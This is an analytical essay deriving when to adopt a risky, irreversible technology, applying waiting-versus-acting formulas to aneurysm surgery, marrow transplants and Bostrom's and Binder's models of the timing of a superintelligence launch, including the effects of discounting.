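# When to Adopt a Risky Technology: How Discounting and Diminishing Returns to Lifespan Change the Timing

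## The choice between acting now and waiting for a lower risk

A patient with a life-threatening disease may have to choose between a dangerous operation today and a safer one in a few years. Waiting lowers the chance of dying in surgery but raises the chance of dying from the disease first. Anyone faces the same choice if they can take a step that might kill them but would otherwise lengthen or improve their life, and that step is becoming safer. To compare the options, they need to know how large the risk is now, how fast it is falling, how likely they are to die while waiting, and how much they stand to gain. The answer also depends on how much they value years of life that come later, and how much they would value an eleventh extra decade once they had ten.

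Surgery to repair an abdominal aortic aneurysm became safer when a new method arrived. The aneurysm is a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst, often fatally. The older repair opens the abdomen, while the newer one, endovascular repair, lines the artery from inside. *A primer on infrarenal abdominal aortic aneurysms* reports that among matched Medicare patients in the United States, 5.2% died within 30 days or during the hospital stay after open surgery, against 1.6% after endovascular repair. A patient who waited for the newer method would have cut the risk of dying from the operation by about two-thirds, provided the aneurysm did not burst first. The survival advantage had faded by eight years, when 55% of each group had died, and aneurysms ruptured more often after endovascular repair (5.4% against 1.4%).

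Medical decision analysts, who compare treatments by the expected length and quality of patients' lives, have studied the timing problem one disease at a time. Economists who work on investment under uncertainty study a related problem, in which a firm that cannot reverse an investment may do better to wait until it knows more. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) gives the most fully worked model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to be launched. Binder (2021) had already built a smaller model of this kind for artificial general intelligence in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he thought that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

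Several writers have likened building such a system to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery, because waiting is not safe either, with some 170,000 people already dying every day. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease and perhaps several months to live without treatment. The risk of death on any one day is small, but it adds up. Bypass surgery carries a much larger risk on a single day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. The comparison illustrates the arithmetic well but is weaker on who decides, since a patient risks one life and a launch would risk everyone's. Bostrom's restriction to the interests of existing people is also open to objection.

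### Terms

*Adoption* means taking the risky, irreversible step, such as an operation or a launch. It is either immediately fatal or successful. The *adoption risk*, P(t), is the chance that adoption at time t is fatal. A person's yearly chance of dying is m0 before adoption and m1, which is usually lower, after a successful adoption.

If the death rate stays constant at m, the share of people still alive after t years is e^(−mt). Adding up those shares over all future years gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so a death rate of 2.5% a year means 40 years. Doctors use the same shortcut, called DEALE (declining exponential approximation of life expectancy). Hozo, Guyatt and Djulbegovic (2025), in *Converting Evidence‐Based Summary of Findings Evidence Tables*, recommend it for quick use at the bedside. They say it comes close for patients over 50, but can understate life expectancy by up to four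 years for a 40-year-old whose disease adds less than 5% a year to the death rate. Real death rates climb with age. Under the Gompertz law, they double over a fixed interval of years. Lee, Boscardin and colleagues (2014) used this law to build a life-expectancy calculator in *Individualizing Life Expectancy Estimates for Older Adults Using the Gompertz Law*.

Patients care about the quality of their lives as well as the length. Health economists therefore multiply each year by a weight for its quality, which gives *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). On the usual scale, which *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* traces to the early 1970s, a year in perfect health counts 1 and being dead counts 0, so two years at a weight of 0.5 make one QALY. The *quality ratio*, k, is the weight of a year after successful adoption divided by the weight of a year before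 it. It can be 1 or less. Alessandrino, Della Porta and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal timing of allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, studied marrow transplants for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of blood cancers. They gave a weight of 0.95 to life in the low-risk stage and an average of 0.90 to life after a transplant, because about 30% of recipients develop a chronic complication. That makes k slightly less than 0.95, so any extra years these patients gain would be of somewhat lower quality.

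### Whether the step is worth taking at all

Suppose that the only options are to adopt today or never. A person who never adopts can expect 1/m0 more years. A person who adopts survives with probability 1 − p, and can then expect 1/m1 years, each worth k times as much as a year before. The two prospects are equal when

p = 1 − m1 / (k × m0).

The *break-even risk* is the risk below which adopting now beats never adopting. If quality of life is the same either way, it depends only on the ratio of life expectancy after successful adoption to life expectancy without adoption. If success would double a person's remaining years, the break-even risk is 50%, whether the doubling is from one year to two or from 40 to 80.

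Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. He also runs a much more modest case, in which success adds only 20 years, and there it falls to 33.3%. The forum edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the results for three quality ratios:

| Years expected without adoption | Years expected after success | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
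|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 40 | 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 40-year figure is the rounded difference between worldwide life expectancy at birth (about 73 years) and the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400-year figure comes from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, which Bostrom gives as 0.05% to 0.08% a year. He assumes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's death rate at about 0.07% a year permanently, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). He calls this conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents, and superintelligence might prevent many of those too.

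The break-even risk depends little on the exact life expectancy after success. Across Bostrom's whole range of death rates, that life expectancy would run from 1,250 to 2,000 years, and by the same formula the break-even risk would move only from 96.8% to 98.0%. Whether success would stop ageing at all matters much more, as the drop to 33.3% shows, but the model assumes this medical result without offering evidence for it. In one copy of the paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum edition he calls it "plausible", which seems the better word because the conclusion rests on an assumed cure.

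The formula compares expected years of life. It gives the thousandth year of a life the same weight as the coming year and leaves out the option of waiting, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk.

### Whether it is worth taking now

A step can pass the break-even test and still be premature. In the transplant study, Alessandrino and colleagues used records of 660 patients who received supportive care and 449 who had transplants to estimate life expectancy under different policies. In one of their two models, a 40-year-old who has a transplant on entering the low-risk stage gains 7.05 years compared with never having one, so the transplant is well worth having. But waiting until the disease reaches the intermediate stage raises the gain to 10.77 years. Waiting a further year after that reduces it to 7.29.

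For 60-year-olds the order reverses. A transplant in the low-risk stage gives 3.97 years, while waiting for the intermediate stage gives 2.67. The model stops allowing transplants at 65, which probably explains much of the difference, because an older patient who waits may lose the chance to have one.

A step can also fail the test today and pass it later. In the study's other model, which stages the disease by an older scoring system, an immediate transplant in the low-risk stage loses 0.60 years compared with never having one. Waiting until the next stage to have the transplant gains a 40-year-old 6.37 years. A patient who compared only "now" with "never" at diagnosis would reject the transplant and miss this gain.

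Waiting helps in these cases for a different reason than in Bostrom's model. Early in the disease, patients die at a low rate, so the risk of the transplant is large compared with the danger it removes. As the disease advances, that danger grows, and the transplant becomes more worthwhile even though it gets no safer.

### Later years and added years

So far, the analysis has given every year of life the same value, regardless of when it comes or how many other years the person has. Many people do not value their lives this way. They may value later years less than earlier ones, and may value each additional year less the more years they already have.

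*Discounting* in the strict sense, or pure time preference, means caring less about a year of life merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year that begins 23 years from now counts about half as much as the present one, even for someone certain to live through it.

The other is *diminishing returns to lifespan*, where each added year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom illustrates it with a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining life and tails kills them at once. The flip doesn't change their expected number of years, so a person who valued all years equally would be indifferent to it, and would accept if heads came with one bonus year. Few people would take the original bet, and Bostrom suspects that many would still refuse with the bonus year. Someone who refuses even then is averse to gambling with lifespan, but may have no preference for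 early years over late ones.

Discounting and diminishing returns to lifespan are easy to confuse because, in an ordinary life, later years are also additional years. But suppose doctors could suspend a patient for a century and then revive her for ten more years. At a 3% discount rate, those ten years would count for about a twentieth of what they would count for now. Diminishing returns alone would not reduce their value, because she would not have lived any more years while suspended.

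The chance of dying before a benefit arrives reduces the expected benefit, and the death rate already accounts for this separately from time preference. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, a person has a 78% chance of being alive in ten years, so a benefit due then counts at 78% of its value before any time preference is applied. Economists sometimes include the risk of death in a single discount rate, but Bostrom warns against doing so when the model handles mortality separately. Someone who added the 2.5% to the discount rate would count it twice before adoption and keep applying it after a successful adoption, when the actual death rate had fallen to 0.07%. If successful adoption raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, this error alone would lower the calculated break-even risk from 97.1% to 48.6%.

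### The basic model

In Bostrom's basic model, a person can adopt the technology once, at any time, and cannot undo it. The death rate is constant at m0 before adoption and constant at m1 after a success. Failure means immediate death. The adoption risk starts at p0 and falls by a fixed share, g, of its current value each year, so that P(t) = p0 × e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g). If g is 10%, a risk of 20% becomes 18% after one year, 16.2% after two and about 7% after ten. Apart from this steady decline, nobody in the model learns anything about the risk while waiting.

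Life expectancy then has two parts: the years a person can expect to live before the chosen adoption date, and the years expected after a successful adoption, multiplied by the chance of reaching that date and the chance of surviving the adoption. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and life expectancy is 40 years without the technology and 1,400 years after adopting it successfully. Adopting at once gives 700 expected years. A person who waits one year has a 97.5% chance of surviving that year and then faces a risk of 45%, which gives about 752 expected years. Waiting therefore adds about 52 years, even though a 50% risk is already far below the break-even level. With a starting risk of 5%, the same wait loses about 25 years, because there is little risk left to remove and the chance of dying in the meantime is unchanged. The *stopping risk*, at or below which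 adopting now is better than waiting any longer, lies between 5% and 50%.

Sweeting (2017), in *Using predictions from a joint model for longitudinal and survival data*, makes the same calculation for aneurysm surgery, adding the years before the operation to the years after it and reducing the latter by the risk of dying in surgery. But in his data that risk rises with age, from 0.6% for patients under 66 to 3.0% for those 86 and older. Waiting is reasonable because small aneurysms seldom burst. For a 65-year-old with a 3.5 cm aneurysm, he estimates that the best time to operate is when it reaches about 4.7 cm, well below the 5.5 cm at which British surgeons generally consider surgery, though the gain in life expectancy is only 0.118 years.

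A smooth decline in risk is a simplification, and for some procedures the risk rises instead. The assumption of a constant death rate before adoption is also doubtful, especially for an older person. Treating death and success as the only outcomes leaves out transplant patients who survive with a chronic complication. Bostrom grants that superintelligence could be deployed gradually rather than launched in a single event, but he expects the main considerations to still apply.

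## How to find the risk at which waiting should stop

For the person with 40 expected years without the technology and 1,400 with it, waiting a year is worthwhile at a risk of 50% but not at 5%. The risk at which waiting should stop is therefore between 5% and 50%.

In an appendix, Bostrom finds the risk at which waiting should stop for someone who values every year of life equally. He writes the person's expected years of life as a function of the adoption date and calculates how the total changes as that date moves later. The answer depends only on the two death rates and on how fast the risk is falling.

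### Expected years as a function of the date

Suppose a person plans to adopt at time t if they are still alive. Their expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1.

The part before the plus sign covers the years before the chosen date, and the part after it covers the years after a success. The first part is zero if they adopt today and approaches 1/m0 as the date moves further into the future.

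The derivative of E(t) is the rate at which expected years rise or fall as the person moves the date later. With a risk that falls at the continuous rate r, it comes to

E′(t) = e^(−m0 t) × [ r × P(t) / m1 + 1 − m0 × (1 − P(t)) / m1 ].

The factor outside the brackets is the chance of living long enough to face the choice. It is always positive, so whether waiting helps depends on the sign of what is inside. The term r × P(t) / m1 is the benefit of a safer step. The risk is falling by r × P(t) a year, and each percentage point removed is worth a hundredth of the years that follow a success. The 1 counts the year lived during each year of waiting. The subtracted term, m0 × (1 − P(t)) / m1, is the loss from people dying while they wait and missing what adoption would have given them. It includes the factor 1 − P(t) because adoption would have killed some of them anyway, half of them at a risk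 of 50%.

In this version of the model, the death rate after a success is constant, so people who survive a ten-year wait can then expect the same 1/m1 further years from a success as if they had adopted immediately. Waiting therefore reduces the expected benefit only because some people die before they adopt. A constant death rate is a strong assumption for real patients, who usually have fewer years left to gain at 70 than at 60.

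Multiplying the brackets by m1 and collecting the terms in P(t) gives

(m0 + r) × P(t) − (m0 − m1).

If this is positive, waiting a little longer raises expected years, and if it is negative, waiting lowers them. It is zero at the stopping risk:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

The date follows from asking how long the risk takes to fall from p0 to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0 / p*).

If the risk is already at or below p*, the best date is today.

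A zero derivative could in principle mark a low point, or one of several peaks. Here it cannot. The risk only ever falls, so it passes p* at most once. Before that moment each further delay adds expected years, and afterwards each further delay takes some away. Expected years therefore climb to a single peak and then decline, and the person can follow a simple rule: wait while the risk is above p*, then act. (If progress speeds up and slows down, there can be more than one peak.)

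The formula for p* does not include the starting risk or the calendar date, so someone who comes to the decision late needs only today's risk, the rate at which it is falling and the two death rates. For a person who expects 40 years without the technology or 1,400 with it, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the stopping risk is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level.

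### A patient waiting for safer surgery

The same calculation applies to a hypothetical patient whose disease gives them a 10% yearly death rate, and so a life expectancy of ten years. A successful operation would raise it to 30 years. The operation currently kills 30% of patients, and surgeons are reducing that risk by a fifth each year. In symbols, m0 is 0.10, m1 is 1/30, p0 is 0.30 and r is −ln(0.8), or 0.223.

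The break-even risk is 1 − (1/30)/0.10, which is 66.7%. At 30% the operation is plainly better than never having one, since it offers 21 expected years against ten. The stopping risk is much lower:

p* = (0.10 − 0.0333) / (0.10 + 0.223) = 20.6%.

The patient should wait until the risk has fallen from 30% to 20.6%, which takes about 1.7 years.

| Length of wait | Chance of living to the operation | Risk of the operation | Expected years in total |
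|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30.0% | 21.0 |
| 1 year | 90.5% | 24.0% | 21.6 |
| 1.7 years | 84.6% | 20.6% | 21.7 |
| 3 years | 74.1% | 15.4% | 21.4 |
| 5 years | 60.7% | 9.8% | 20.3 |
| 10 years | 36.8% | 3.2% | 17.0 |
| Never operate | – | – | 10.0 |

The terms of the derivative show why expected years peak at a risk of 20.6%. Today, postponing surgery adds expected years at a rate of 2.0 per year of delay because the operation is getting safer, and 1 more because the patient is alive in the meantime. It also loses them at a rate of 2.1 because the disease may kill the patient first, which leaves a net gain of 0.9. When the risk has dropped to 20.6%, the first gain has shrunk to 1.4 because there is less risk left to remove. The loss has grown to 2.4 because patients who die waiting miss a safer operation, and it now equals the two gains combined.

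Waiting the right length of time is worth only about eight months of life to this patient. Operating a year too early or too late loses two to three months of that. Waiting almost four years is no better than operating today, and waiting longer is worse.

A larger danger is misjudging how fast surgery is improving. If the risk were falling by only 10% a year, the stopping risk would be 32.5%, and the patient should have the operation at once. The patient's prognosis matters just as much. If the patient could expect to live only four years with the disease, the stopping risk would be 45.8%, which is also high enough to operate today.

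The formula assumes that the patient can choose any moment. Someone who can reconsider only at a yearly appointment has to compare operating now with waiting a full year, and for this patient operating becomes the better choice once the risk falls to 23.0%, instead of 20.6%. They would wait at 30%, wait again at 24%, and have the operation at the second appointment, when the risk is 19.2%. The formula also requires r rather than the yearly percentage fall in risk. Using 0.20 instead of 0.223 gives a stopping risk of 22.2%, which is slightly too high, and the error grows when progress is fast.

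### Worth taking, but not yet

The stopping risk has a simple relation to the break-even risk. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by m0 gives

p* = (1 − m1/m0) × m0 / (m0 + r).

The part in brackets is the break-even risk when quality of life is the same before and after. The fraction that multiplies it compares the person's yearly chance of dying with r, the rate at which the risk is falling. If the risk isn't falling, r is zero, the fraction is 1 and the two thresholds are equal. The person should then act now or never, because waiting improves nothing. If r equals the person's yearly chance of dying, the fraction is a half. For the patient above, the fraction is 0.31, so waiting should stop when the risk falls to 20.6%, rather than at the break-even risk of 66.7%.

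When the risk of a step lies between the two thresholds, taking it now is better than never taking it, but waiting is better still. Suppose a healthier patient can expect 20 years without the same operation. The break-even risk is 33.3%, so at a 30% risk, surgery today is slightly better than no surgery, with 21 expected years against 20. But the stopping risk is only 6.1%. If this patient waits a little over seven years for the operation to become that safe, they can expect 25.7 years. A doctor who asked only whether surgery is better than no surgery would recommend it today, and the patient would lose almost five expected years.

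Waiting is also better when the risk is above the break-even level. If the risk keeps falling by a constant share, it will eventually drop below any threshold, so a person who would live longer after a success should plan to adopt at some date. Never adopting makes sense only if there is no progress, or if success would not lengthen or improve life.

A similar gap appears in investment decisions. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a firm deciding when to make an irreversible investment in a project. Investing gives up the option to invest later on better terms, so the project should be worth enough to make up for that loss as well as its cost. A textbook rule leaves out this option and tells the firm to invest as soon as the project is worth more than it costs. For parameter values that McDonald and Siegel thought reasonable, the firm should wait until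 the project is worth about twice its cost. The ratio is similar for the patient with ten years to live. At the stopping risk, surgery offers 23.8 expected years, more than twice what the patient would have without it.

The reasons for waiting differ, though. In the investment model, the project's value moves unpredictably, and a firm that waits can see how the value has changed before committing. The patient learns nothing while waiting and gains only because surgery improves on a schedule they already know. A patient who might also learn whether the operation is safer than it seemed would have another reason to wait, which the formula leaves out.

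The split into two factors still holds if life after a success is better as well as longer. The quality ratio, k, affects only the break-even risk. Since the break-even risk can never exceed 100%, the stopping risk can never exceed m0 / (m0 + r), however good the new life is, as Bostrom points out. With a death rate of 2.5% a year and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, this ceiling is 19.2%. A person promised a life a thousand times better than their present one should therefore still wait if the risk is 30%. Their present life counts for very little in comparison, so all that matters is their chance of surviving to reach the better one.

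### How long Bostrom's model would have people wait

Bostrom applies the formula to superintelligence, again with 40 and 1,400 expected years. The table below shows some of his waiting times for four starting risks. The stopping risks in the second column follow from the formula.

| Fall in risk each year | Stopping risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
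| 0% | 97.1% | now | now | now | now |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | now | now | now | 31.4 years (Bostrom's table: 14.3) |
| 10% | 18.6% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

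Waits are longest when progress is moderately fast. Very slow progress shortens them because waiting reduces the risk so little. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year. Waiting a year then removes half a percentage point of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived a launch, so the delay lowers the chance of a long life by about 1.25 percentage points. Launching at a 50% risk of killing everyone therefore gives more expected years of life than waiting, but only because waiting leads to almost the same gamble with fewer people alive to benefit.

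Very fast progress makes the wait short for a different reason. It lowers the stopping risk, so the risk has further to fall, but it also makes the risk fall much faster. When progress rises from 10% to 50% a year, the stopping risk drops from 18.6% to 3.4%. But the risk then halves every year instead of every six and a half years, so the wait from a starting risk of 50% shrinks from 9.4 years to 3.9. From that starting risk, waiting is worthwhile only if progress exceeds about 2.3% a year, and the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when progress is roughly 7.6% a year.

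The figure of 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress is almost certainly a misprint for 31.4, which is what the formula gives. A reader who rebuilt the table reported the discrepancy in a comment on Bostrom's forum edition, and recalculating the cell confirms it. The table also gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 80%, where it is correct. The two entries can't both be right, because at 1% a year the risk takes 17 years just to fall from 95% to 80%. Launching after 14.3 years would mean accepting a risk of 82%, well above the stopping risk of 69.3%, and losing about 32 of the 218 expected years that the best date offers. The misprint also makes the waits for the three slowest positive rates look similar, at 16.9, 14.3 and 15.5 years, when the correct waits rise from 16.9 to 31.4 and then fall to 15.5.

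Bostrom concludes that the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years, unless the starting risk is very high and progress is sluggish. That is a fair reading of the table, but the exceptions include many values of risk and progress that people dispute. At 10% progress a year, for example, a starting risk of 80% means a wait of 13.8 years. The model also assumes that both numbers are known. If progress might be either 1% or 10% a year, the stopping risk could be either 69.3% or 18.6%, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

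In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, raising the years on offer from 1,400 to a million shortens the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because the stopping risk is already close to its ceiling. One commenter was therefore wrong to object that a million years would have produced an immediate launch for all but extreme settings. The commenter also claimed that the 1,400 figure had been chosen to make the tables interesting. Bostrom replied that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate how much risk could still raise life expectancy, and pointed to his later models, in which extra years count for less.

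A smaller benefit would change the date far more. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, and the risk fell by 10% a year, waiting should stop when the risk reached 6.4%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that would take 19.5 years. The best date, like the break-even risk, therefore depends mostly on whether success would stop ageing.

Another reader complained that the model often puts the best launch date at a time when most people would call the danger shocking. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% annual progress, the risk is still 32% at the best date. The arithmetic is right, and so is the reason for not waiting longer. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to about 4%, but at a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, only 29% of people now alive would live that long. People alive today could then expect an average of about 414 more years, compared with 774 under the earlier launch.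 Anyone who finds the 32% unacceptable must reject one of the model's assumptions, such as counting every year equally or leaving out everyone not yet born.

The exact dates are not worth planning around. With a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, launching at any time between 5 and 15 years from now gives at least 96% of the expected years that launching at 9.4 years would give. Bostrom also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The calculation is more useful for ruling out bad choices, such as launching immediately, which in this case would lose almost a quarter of the attainable years.

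### When only survival counts

Binder's 2021 model gives nearly the same rule from a simpler goal, which is to maximise the chance that humanity achieves its full potential. In the model, humanity faces a constant yearly chance of extinction until it builds a superintelligent system. Humanity then achieves its full potential if the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably serves human interests, and goes extinct otherwise. Years lived before the launch have no value of their own, and neither does the length of the future after it.

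The chance of the good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch times the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until the launch but raises the chance of success. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing, in proportion to its current size, at the same rate as the background danger is reducing the chance of survival. If the background danger is 1% a year, an 80% chance of success should be rising by 0.8 percentage points a year at launch. Bostrom summarises this as the point where "the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard". The rate that has to match the hazard is the proportional growth in the chance of success, not the yearly share of risk removed, r, which is constant in both models and so would never come to equal the hazard.

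If the launch risk falls at a constant rate r, Binder's rule gives a stopping risk of m0 / (m0 + r), where m0 now stands for the yearly chance of extinction. This is the same as the ceiling in Bostrom's model, because in both cases the future after a success is worth so much more than the time before it that only the chance of reaching that future matters.

The two models give almost the same answer when their inputs are the same. With a background rate of 2.5% and 10% progress, the stopping risk is 19.2% by Binder's rule and 18.6% by Bostrom's. But Binder's background danger is the extinction of everyone, which he illustrates with a rate of 0.1% a year. At that rate the stopping risk is just under 1%, about a twentieth of Bostrom's. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from whether the danger of waiting is a person's own death or humanity's extinction, because a person who will probably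 die within decades has much more reason to hurry than a civilisation that might last for centuries.

Binder saw a danger in that difference, because selfish actors will use the higher background rate. A government that estimated its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% would launch once the launch risk fell to about 9%. Suppose the launch risk is 12%, and researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 6%. The government would have waited at 12% but would launch at 6%, which is six times the risk that is optimal for humanity. Better safety methods could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, at least for a time.

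His model also limits the wait regardless of how safety improves. A launch can never be more than 100% safe, so delay is pointless once the chance of surviving the wait drops below today's chance of success. By the same reasoning, if only the chance of a successful operation mattered, no delay beyond 3.6 years would be worthwhile for the patient with ten years to live, whose operation succeeds 70% of the time today. Counting the years lived while waiting raises the limit to six years. This patient should therefore take the 30% risk today rather than wait seven years, even for a perfectly safe operation.

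## How a discount rate moves the date

The stopping risk of 18.6% in the last section applies to someone who values a year in the distant future as much as this one. Most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away, so a person who cares less about later years will value them far less. If a successful adoption only makes life longer, that person should be in less of a hurry to adopt. But if it also makes life better, an impatient person wants the improvement soon, and a higher discount rate can bring the best date forward.

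### Adding the discount rate to the formula

At a discount rate of ρ, a year of life t years from now has weight e^(−ρt). Before adoption, the death rate is m0 and the chance of living that long is e^(−m0 t), so the person values that year at e^(−(m0 + ρ)t). Successful adoption lowers the death rate but doesn't change the discount rate.

With a discount rate ρ, life without adoption is worth 1/(m0 + ρ) years of present quality, and life after a success is worth k/(m1 + ρ) such years, valued on the day of adoption. At a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth 18.2 years, and one of 1,400 years is worth 32.6 if quality is unchanged. Discounting therefore reduces the value of life after a success from 35 times that of life without adoption to 1.8 times.

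In the appendices to his paper, Bostrom puts these values into the earlier calculation. A person who plans to adopt at time t can expect

E(t) = (1 − e^(−(m0 + ρ)t)) / (m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) × (1 − P(t)) × k / (m1 + ρ).

The derivative shows whether a slightly later date is better:

E′(t) = e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) × [ r × P(t) × k / (m1 + ρ) + 1 − (m0 + ρ) × (1 − P(t)) × k / (m1 + ρ) ].

Multiplying the brackets by (m1 + ρ)/k and collecting the terms in P(t) gives

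(m0 + ρ + r) × P(t) − [ m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k ],

which is zero at the stopping risk:

p* = [ m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k ] / (m0 + ρ + r).

When ρ is 0 and k is 1, this formula reduces to the one in the last section, and the rule for using it is the same. Bostrom's derivation has a wrong sign in an exponent in the line before he solves for the date, but his formula for the date is correct.

Discounting also changes the break-even risk to 1 − (m1 + ρ) / (k × (m0 + ρ)). At a 3% discount rate and unchanged quality, it falls from 97.1% to 44.2%, so someone who discounts at that rate would rather never have the technology than take it with a 50% chance of dying.

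### When success only makes life longer

If quality stays the same, k is 1 and the discount rate cancels out of the top of the formula:

p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r).

Now a higher discount rate always lowers the stopping risk and lengthens the wait. This is because adopting successfully today doesn't make the coming year any better than waiting would. It only raises the chance of being alive in later years, which count for less at a higher discount rate. The danger of adopting comes immediately, so discounting doesn't reduce it.

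Bostrom calculates the best waiting times for three discount rates, which he calls low (1.5%), medium (3%) and high (5%). For a starting risk of 50% and unchanged quality, they compare with his undiscounted results as follows:

| Fall in risk each year | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | now | now | never | never |
| 0.1% | now | now | 142.3 years | 447.5 years |
| 1% | now | 3.0 years | 29.1 years | 55.7 years |
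| 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Discounting matters little when progress is fast and a great deal when it is slow. For anyone who would have waited anyway, it adds the same amount of time whatever the starting risk:

(1/r) × ln(1 + ρ / (m0 + r)).

At a 3% discount rate, this comes to less than a month if the risk halves every year, two years if it falls by 10% a year, and about 61 years if it falls by 1% a year.

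Bostrom concludes that discounting alone pushes the launch later but "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high". This fairly describes the rows with 10% progress or more, but in the slower rows his medium rate turns an immediate launch at a 50% risk into a wait of 29 or 142 years. Someone who expects safety research to progress slowly therefore has to settle on a discount rate before they can learn much from the model.

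### Waits that outlast everyone alive

With a 3% discount rate and 0.1% progress, the best wait ranges from 142 years at a starting risk of 50% to 825 years at 99%. With a 5% discount rate, the longest is 1,130 years. In Bostrom's tables, these figures appear directly below a row that says "Never" for the same starting risks, but for people now alive the two answers are the same.

At a death rate of 2.5% a year, only 2.9% of people alive today would still be living after 142 years. After 612 years, the published wait for a starting risk of 80%, about one in 4.4 million would be left. After 825 years, about nine of today's eight billion people would remain. These figures are too high because real death rates climb with age. Without some other medical breakthrough, nobody alive today would live to any of these dates.

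The expected benefit is equally small. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 0.1% a year, and the discount rate is 3%. Compared with never launching, a plan to launch in 142 years is worth about 54 minutes of present life to each person. The formula gives a date only because a risk that keeps falling eventually drops below any threshold, and even a tiny chance of a small benefit is worth more than never launching.

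Some of the shorter waits mean almost as little. With 1% progress and a starting risk of 80%, the best wait is 75.8 years, by which time only 15% of people would still be alive, even with a constant death rate. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 29.1 years and about half would live to see the launch, but the plan is worth only about 2.5% more than never launching. For someone with this discount rate who expects this little progress, the useful advice is not to launch at today's risk, and the exact year adds almost nothing to that advice.

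### When success also makes life better

In many other waiting problems, impatience makes people act sooner. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, looked for a common rule behind such decisions in biology, economics and machine learning. They conclude that one should wait while the reward's percentage growth rate is above the discount rate, and act when the two are equal. Their discount rate includes the chance of dying, which Bostrom counts separately. In one of their examples, a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year. The best time to collect it is after 20 years at a discount rate of 5%, and after 10 years at 10%.

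The person in that example has nothing to enjoy until they collect, whereas someone waiting to adopt a technology that would only lengthen their life already has a life just as good as the one to come. Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. As Bostrom points out, a patient who postpones an operation also postpones the better health that would follow.

Discounting therefore has two opposing effects on the decision. It reduces the value of a success, because most of the added years are far away, which favours waiting. It also makes delay worse, because everything that follows a success arrives later, which favours acting. The table below shows both effects for a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The entries are the years of life, at present quality, that a person gains or loses per year of delay.

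| Effect of waiting | No discounting, k = 2 | 3% discounting, k = 2 | 3% discounting, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step becomes safer | +59.0 | +1.37 | +0.69 |
| The person lives the year in between | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| The person may die first | −56.0 | −1.30 | −0.65 |
| The benefits come later | 0 | −1.56 | −0.78 |
| Net effect (rounded) | +4.0 | −0.49 | +0.25 |

Without discounting, a success is worth 2,800 years at present quality, so the gain in safety from waiting and the danger of dying first far outweigh everything else. The gain is slightly larger, so the person should wait. At a 3% discount rate, a success is worth only 65 years. Both the gain and the danger shrink in proportion, while the year lived while waiting keeps its full value. If nothing else changed, the case for waiting would be very strong. But waiting also delays the benefits, a loss worth 1.56 years, so the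 person should act at once.

When a success leaves quality of life unchanged (k = 1), the loss from receiving the benefits later is (1 − P) × ρ / (m1 + ρ). Both 1 − P and ρ / (m1 + ρ) are less than 1, so this loss is always smaller than the one year that the person lives in the meantime, and discounting always delays adoption. Doubling the quality of life after a success doubles the loss, which can then exceed the year gained.

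### Where the effect changes direction

Bostrom notes that discounting delays a launch when there is no difference in quality and hastens it when the difference is "sufficiently large". He doesn't say how large, but the threshold follows from his formula for the stopping risk.

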